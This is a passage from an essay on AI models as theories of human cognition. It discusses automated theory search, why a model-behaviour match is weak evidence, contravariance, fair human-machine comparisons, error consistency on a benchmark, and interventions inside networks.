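So far these systems have mostly produced better theories for single tasks. DataDIVER searched each of its five data sets separately and found quite different programs, such as one for people that overwrites values and one for monkeys that tracks novelty separately from reward. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that similar reward tasks may involve different mental processes. That is possible, but separate searches tend to find different programs, so these results don't rule out a single program that works for all five data sets. Auto-Psych likewise produced one theory for coin flips, another for words and a third for numbers.

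AutoCog has made more progress towards breadth, because a theory has to explain all the experiments in a run. But these experiments vary only the products and the experts, and the two human runs ended with different theories, one that changes how much each expert counts and one that changes how much each rating point counts. A natural next step would be to test a single program that does both on all 20 experiments. The ARC study covers the most varied problems, but it found a set of tendencies across them, not a program that can do a new puzzle as a person would.

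Part of the reason is that a search gives a program no credit for performing well on a second task if the score includes only the first. Jagadish and colleagues propose making generalisation across tasks and populations part of the score.

The choice of experiments is harder to fix. All of these systems use tasks that are easy to write as code and, when new data are needed, to run on a web page. Jagadish and colleagues point out that a search can't discover anything its language for describing tasks leaves out, and that perception, conversation and social behaviour are hard to describe in such a language. Even within a task, the systems choose experiments that distinguish between the current theories rather than situations people often meet. In the coin-flip study, 453 of the 576 pairs that Auto-Psych chose had the longest sequences allowed. Brunswik would have objected to such a sample.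 The theories may also resemble one another because the same few language models write them all.

In Eckstein and colleagues' data, the same people did three learning tasks. This would allow a more demanding search, which could score each program on how well it predicts a person's choices in the third task using only parameters fitted to the first two. Predicting one task perfectly would not improve a program's score unless the program also captured something about the person that carries over between tasks.

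## What a match between a model and a person can show

The three best theories that AutoCog found for numerical ratings had almost the same error, but they can't all be right about how the same person chooses. A good match with behaviour is therefore not enough to identify the process behind it. Yet when a model behaves like people, researchers often infer that people work the same way.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set this reasoning out as a formal argument: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what people do; this model correlates with them; therefore it does what people do. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false, and Guest and Martin doubt that anybody would defend it if asked. They cite rodent data that correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.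 Researchers can defend the reverse premise, that a model which does what people do will correlate with data from people. But then inferring from a correlation that the model does what people do is a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. Concluding that someone has flu because they have a fever is the same mistake, since people with flu usually have a fever but most people with a fever don't have flu.

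Guest and Martin also complain that researchers count a model's successes in its favour but rarely count its failures against it. A change to a photograph's pixels that is too small for people to notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Researchers seldom conclude from this that such networks don't recognise objects as people do, and usually say instead that the network needs different training or a different design.

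One defence of this habit comes from *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which describes neural networks as a language in which researchers can state many hypotheses. On this view, the panda refutes only one network, and another may do better, as ResNet-50 did on shapes after training on repainted photographs. But by the same reasoning, one network's success doesn't count in favour of neural networks in general.

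The claim that people "work like" a model must also specify the level at which the two match. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a mechanical clock and a digital clock solve the same problem with different machinery. In Marr's terms, the clocks match at the top level and differ at lower levels. Da Pelo and colleagues recall Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A model that matched a person at every level would be pointless because it would only be a copy.

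### How much a match is worth

A match can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how often a model with the *wrong* mechanism would have matched too.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 use the same procedure as people, so a model picked at random has a 0.1 probability of being right. On an easy test, 90% of the right models behave like people, but so do 60% of the wrong ones. The matching models are then 90 right ones and 540 wrong ones, so a match raises the probability only to 90/630, or 0.14. If a more varied set of tests still matches 90% of the right models to people but only 5% of the wrong ones, 45 wrong models remain and the probability rises to 90/135, or 0.67.

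| | Right models that match | Wrong models that match | Probability after a match | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 90% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Varied tests | 90% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.01 |

On the easy test, a failure is more informative than a match, because a match multiplies the odds that the model is right by 1.5, while a failure divides them by four. Researchers who explain away failures therefore discard the stronger evidence.

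Repeating the easy test may not help. If a wrong model's matches were independent of each other, ten in a row would raise the probability that the model is right to 0.87. But if a single shortcut lets a wrong model pass all ten tests, ten matches provide no more evidence than one.

The starting probability of 0.1 is a guess, and somebody who started at 0.5 would end at 0.60 or 0.95. Researchers who disagree about the starting probability can still try to agree on how often wrong models match, because they can build some and test them, as Yang and colleagues did with their word counter. Guest and Martin warn that stating an argument in probabilities doesn't make it sound if its premises are untrue, and the 0.67 is a made-up number if nobody has checked how often wrong models match.

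### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that hard tasks screen out wrong models because harder tasks have fewer solutions, a principle they call *contravariance*. Almost any network can learn to tell a circle from a square, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs, so two systems that can both do this are more likely to be alike. Carvalho and Lampinen use the idea to defend naturalistic experiments, since the extra demands of a complicated task make a comparison between a model and a person less ambiguous.

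Part of this is true by definition. If every system that can do the hard task can also do the easy one, the hard task can't have more solutions than the easy one. But a task with fewer solutions can still have very different ones. Chess is hard, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played it differently from him, examining up to 200 million positions a second.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions the solutions do have to be similar. They call two networks "weakly" aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's activity reproduce the other's, which is roughly the kind of match Brain-Score measures. The networks are "strongly" aligned if their individual units correspond, apart from differences in scale. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned at two layers in a row, and that no network of this design can do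 the task with fewer than m working units in the first of those layers. If that layer has d units, then

share of units that correspond ≥ m/d

If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of the units must correspond. The proof relies on how units respond to their input. A common type passes on positive input and otherwise gives zero, so a graph of its response has a kink at zero. Weighted sums can stretch and mix these responses, but they can't remove a kink that the next layer uses. If the two networks had kinks in different places, they would no longer match one layer later.

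According to a second theorem, if two minimal networks (networks with no redundant units) match at the last layer, they almost always have to match at the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the similarities researchers have found between networks and brains are probably not a coincidence.

That conclusion depends on whether brains are minimal. The paper leaves this open, but speculates that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. The second theorem has a condition that is easier to check, which is that the two systems' final outputs must already match, or very nearly. A network and a person with the same score don't meet this condition if they got different questions right. Even a small mismatch in the outputs weakens the guarantee, because the permitted error can grow with each layer the proof works back through.

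Deep Blue is less of a problem for Cao and Yamins than it seems, because they state their principle for networks of a fixed size. Kasparov could not have searched 200 million positions a second, so he and the computer faced the same task under very different limits. Many other comparisons between people and AI also involve different limits. People hold only a few things in mind at once and see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while Centaur can look back over an entire transcript. A hard task narrows the ways that both people and models can solve it, but their different limits may leave them with different solutions.

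Contravariance has some experimental support. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who trained networks repeatedly from different starting points. On harder tasks the networks' activity over time became more similar, even though their weights became more different. But these networks all learned the same tasks in the same way, whereas people and networks learn different tasks in different ways. In the example above, a hard task given to systems with very different limits might cut the share of wrong models that match from 60% only to 40%, rather than to 5%. A match would then raise the probability that the model is right only to 0.20.

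### Unfair comparisons

Some comparisons go wrong because the person and the model weren't taking the same test. *Not Even Wrong* makes this complaint about Centaur, which was given descriptions of experiments, whereas people had done the experiments themselves. Other comparisons go wrong because the model has already seen the answers. Textbooks describe famous psychology experiments along with the mistakes people usually make, so a language model might reproduce a human error because its training data included a description of it.

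In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by writing new questions for their benchmark and keeping 432 of its 544 questions private. They also found signs of a shortcut. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though the researchers had changed a key detail. A model that does this will do well on the original puzzle without having to reason about it.

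An unfair test can also hide an ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float in mid-air, the babies stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests they had expected the floating objects to fall. Babies still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, so a test of how they handle objects could miss what they know about gravity.

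Sometimes a failure does reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure is much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language.

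Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, and adapting the task to each. A network usually receives a photograph that is equally sharp everywhere, while a person sees the edges as a blur, so researchers could blur the edges of the network's copy. A network may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so researchers could make people choose from the same list before concluding that the two see different things.

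A model's supporters may dismiss every failure as a mere performance problem. The cases of the babies and the chimpanzee suggest that, to be fair, supporters should name the obstacle, remove it and accept the result.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing a machine with an imaginary person who makes no errors. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Kelly and colleagues avoided it by testing people. On the 315 questions they first tried out, written to be easy for people, only 80% of individual answers were right.

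### The same scores with different mistakes

Two systems that are nearly always right will agree on most questions, however they work. If a person and a network each get 90% right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

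If a model and a person would agree on 82% of questions by chance and they agree on 91%, their consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. If they agree on 82%, it is zero, even though they agree on most questions. When both score highly, their mistakes are therefore more revealing than their successes.

Humanity's First Exam suggests that models and people make different mistakes. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The models as a group were best at mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and worst at vision (83%). The order was reversed for people, who scored 76% on the mathematical questions and 84% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects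 and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

The percentages for people and models aren't directly comparable. People answered all 315 trial questions, while the models' figures come from the 136 that remained after checking. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model failed, and later dropped those that too many people got wrong. These choices could also distort the order of the categories, but the order was the same for the five models used to write the questions when they were scored on all 315.

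The benchmark groups its questions in fours, each an original with three close variants, and the researchers asked every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 answers right for about 70% of the groups. The estimated figure was 92.4%, so it tends to miss the same questions each time. Different models also share mistakes. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

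Such repeatable mistakes are useful for comparing mechanisms. But people answered only the original questions, once each, so we don't know which variants they would get wrong or how reliable they would be over 16 answers. Some human mistakes resembled those of the models. When asked about a treaty at an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

Extra reasoning helped much more with mathematics than with vision. Gemini 4 Carbon got whole groups of mathematical questions right 55% of the time at low reasoning effort and 97.5% at high effort, but on vision it rose only from 67% to 70%. Something other than reasoning time evidently limited the model on vision. Following Firestone, researchers could next test whether it loses details when it takes in the picture or misjudges details it has.

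### A tool instead of a copy

Iris van Rooij and colleagues object more broadly to treating AI systems as models of people. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they argue that such systems are at best "decoys", and that psychologists who mistake them for minds will end up with an impoverished view of human thought. They want AI to return to an older role, providing concepts, simulations and proofs that help cognitive scientists work out what a theory implies. For example, a theorist might prove that a proposed way of making decisions would take centuries on a problem of realistic size. That would count against the theory even if it matched people's behaviour on every small laboratory task.

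They also offer a proof that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and suitable human behaviour. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that no efficient method can always do this, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is in fact easy. As the situations become more complicated, the computation needed soon exceeds what any real computer could do.

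Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that learning is intractable when the link between situations and behaviour could be almost anything, but human behaviour is highly structured. Similarly, no program can compress every possible computer file, but photographs compress very well. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that behaviour of that kind is still hard to learn. They would also have to account for how each learning method finds some patterns more easily than others.

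This objection defeats the proof as an argument about what AI can achieve. Centaur already predicts people's choices much better than chance, which doesn't contradict a theorem about the worst case but does show that at least some human behaviour isn't the worst case. The recommendation to use AI as a tool still stands, because it doesn't depend on the proof. Carvalho and Lampinen partly agree with this recommendation. They cite van Rooij's earlier work for the point that abstract theories can be intractable on real problems, and they too want an explanation simpler than the network.

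### Intervening inside a network

Researchers can learn more about a network's procedure by changing its internal activity than by looking at its answers. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* recommends Distributed Alignment Search, a method by Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others, to test whether a network contains the steps of a simpler model.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers. One theory is that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal and then adds the third. The search goes as follows:

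1. The researchers write the theory as a small program with a variable for the subtotal.
2. They choose a layer of the network. The subtotal may be spread over many units, so they look for it in combinations of units, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another.
3. They run the network on 2, 3 and 4, and separately on 6, 1 and 5. They copy the values of the chosen combinations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish.
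4. They make the same swap in the small program. Its subtotal changes from 5 to 7, so its answer changes from 9 to 11.
5. They adjust the combinations, but not the network's own weights, until the network's answers after such swaps agree with the program's as often as possible. They then test the result on new numbers.

Under a rival theory, the network adds the last two numbers first, so swapping that subtotal would give 2 + 6, or 8. The two theories predict the same answer to every ordinary sum, but different answers after a swap.

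This is better evidence than a correlation, because a network can carry information that it never uses. But with enough freedom, the search might find a way of forcing the network to give the predicted answers, even if it doesn't normally work that way. One safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, the result is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

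Researchers could also use the method to settle whether Centaur goes through different steps when predicting what a gambler will do than when predicting what someone recalling a list will do, which Orr and colleagues left open.

Success would still show only how the network works. Psychologists can't copy a subtotal from one person's head into another's, so they need less direct tests. If people store the subtotal, having just worked out 2 + 3 + 4 might help them more with 1 + 4 + 8, which has the same subtotal, than with 1 + 6 + 6, which doesn't. Signs of the subtotal in brain activity after the second number would also be evidence that people store it, especially if disrupting that activity led to the errors the theory predicts.

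### Explaining behaviour by the data

Another approach is to look for what in a model's training data caused its behaviour. For example, Carvalho and Lampinen cite Hermann and colleagues, who traced networks' bias towards texture partly to the way developers alter pictures during training.

Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and language models favour believable conclusions when they reason. Their study also included a card puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but many people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. The psychologist Leda Cosmides explained this by proposing that people have a special ability to detect cheats.

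Carvalho and Lampinen report the study's argument that this explanation is too specific to the card puzzle. Content also affects how people and models judge other arguments, including ones with no social rule to break. A learned habit of expecting what is usually true could explain all of these cases.

The similarity between people and models shows that a system can have these biases without an evolved cheat detector. It doesn't show that models acquire them from facts about the world, because models also learn from text written by people who already have the biases. To separate these two possible sources, researchers could train a model on text generated by a program that reasons perfectly about a world in which some conclusions are usually true. If the biases still appeared, the model couldn't have copied them from people.

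The theory predicts that people's bias depends on their experience. Psychologists could teach two groups about invented worlds in which different conclusions are usually true, then give both groups the same logic problems. Each group should tend to accept the conclusions that are usually true in its own world. If both groups made the same mistakes, that would count against the theory, however closely language models matched people on the original problems.

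### From data to mathematics

Sometimes researchers can derive a network's behaviour from its data instead of discovering it by experiment. Children often learn broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish, and neural networks do the same. In 2019, Andrew Saxe and colleagues explained why this happens in networks that are simple enough to analyse because each layer only computes weighted sums.

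They broke the training data down into independent distinctions, each with a strength, s, which is larger if the distinction accounts for more of the differences between things. Let a be how much of a distinction the network has learned. In suitable units of time, and with two layers of weights,

speed of learning = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. Suppose a starts at 0.01, the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 3, and the distinction between birds and fish has a strength of 1. The network half-learns the first distinction by time 0.95 and the second by time 2.30. A steady learning process thus produces what looks like a series of stages. A network with only one layer of weights doesn't start slowly in this way.

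This explains the behaviour of these simplified networks completely. The same explanation is therefore plausible for more complicated networks, but researchers have to check that by experiment. The order in which children learn distinctions is only weak evidence that it applies to them, since almost any sensible learner would pick up the most obvious distinctions first. Timing is a stricter test. Psychologists could invent a set of creatures, control the strength of each distinction between them, and see whether people suddenly grasp each distinction at about the relative time the equation predicts.
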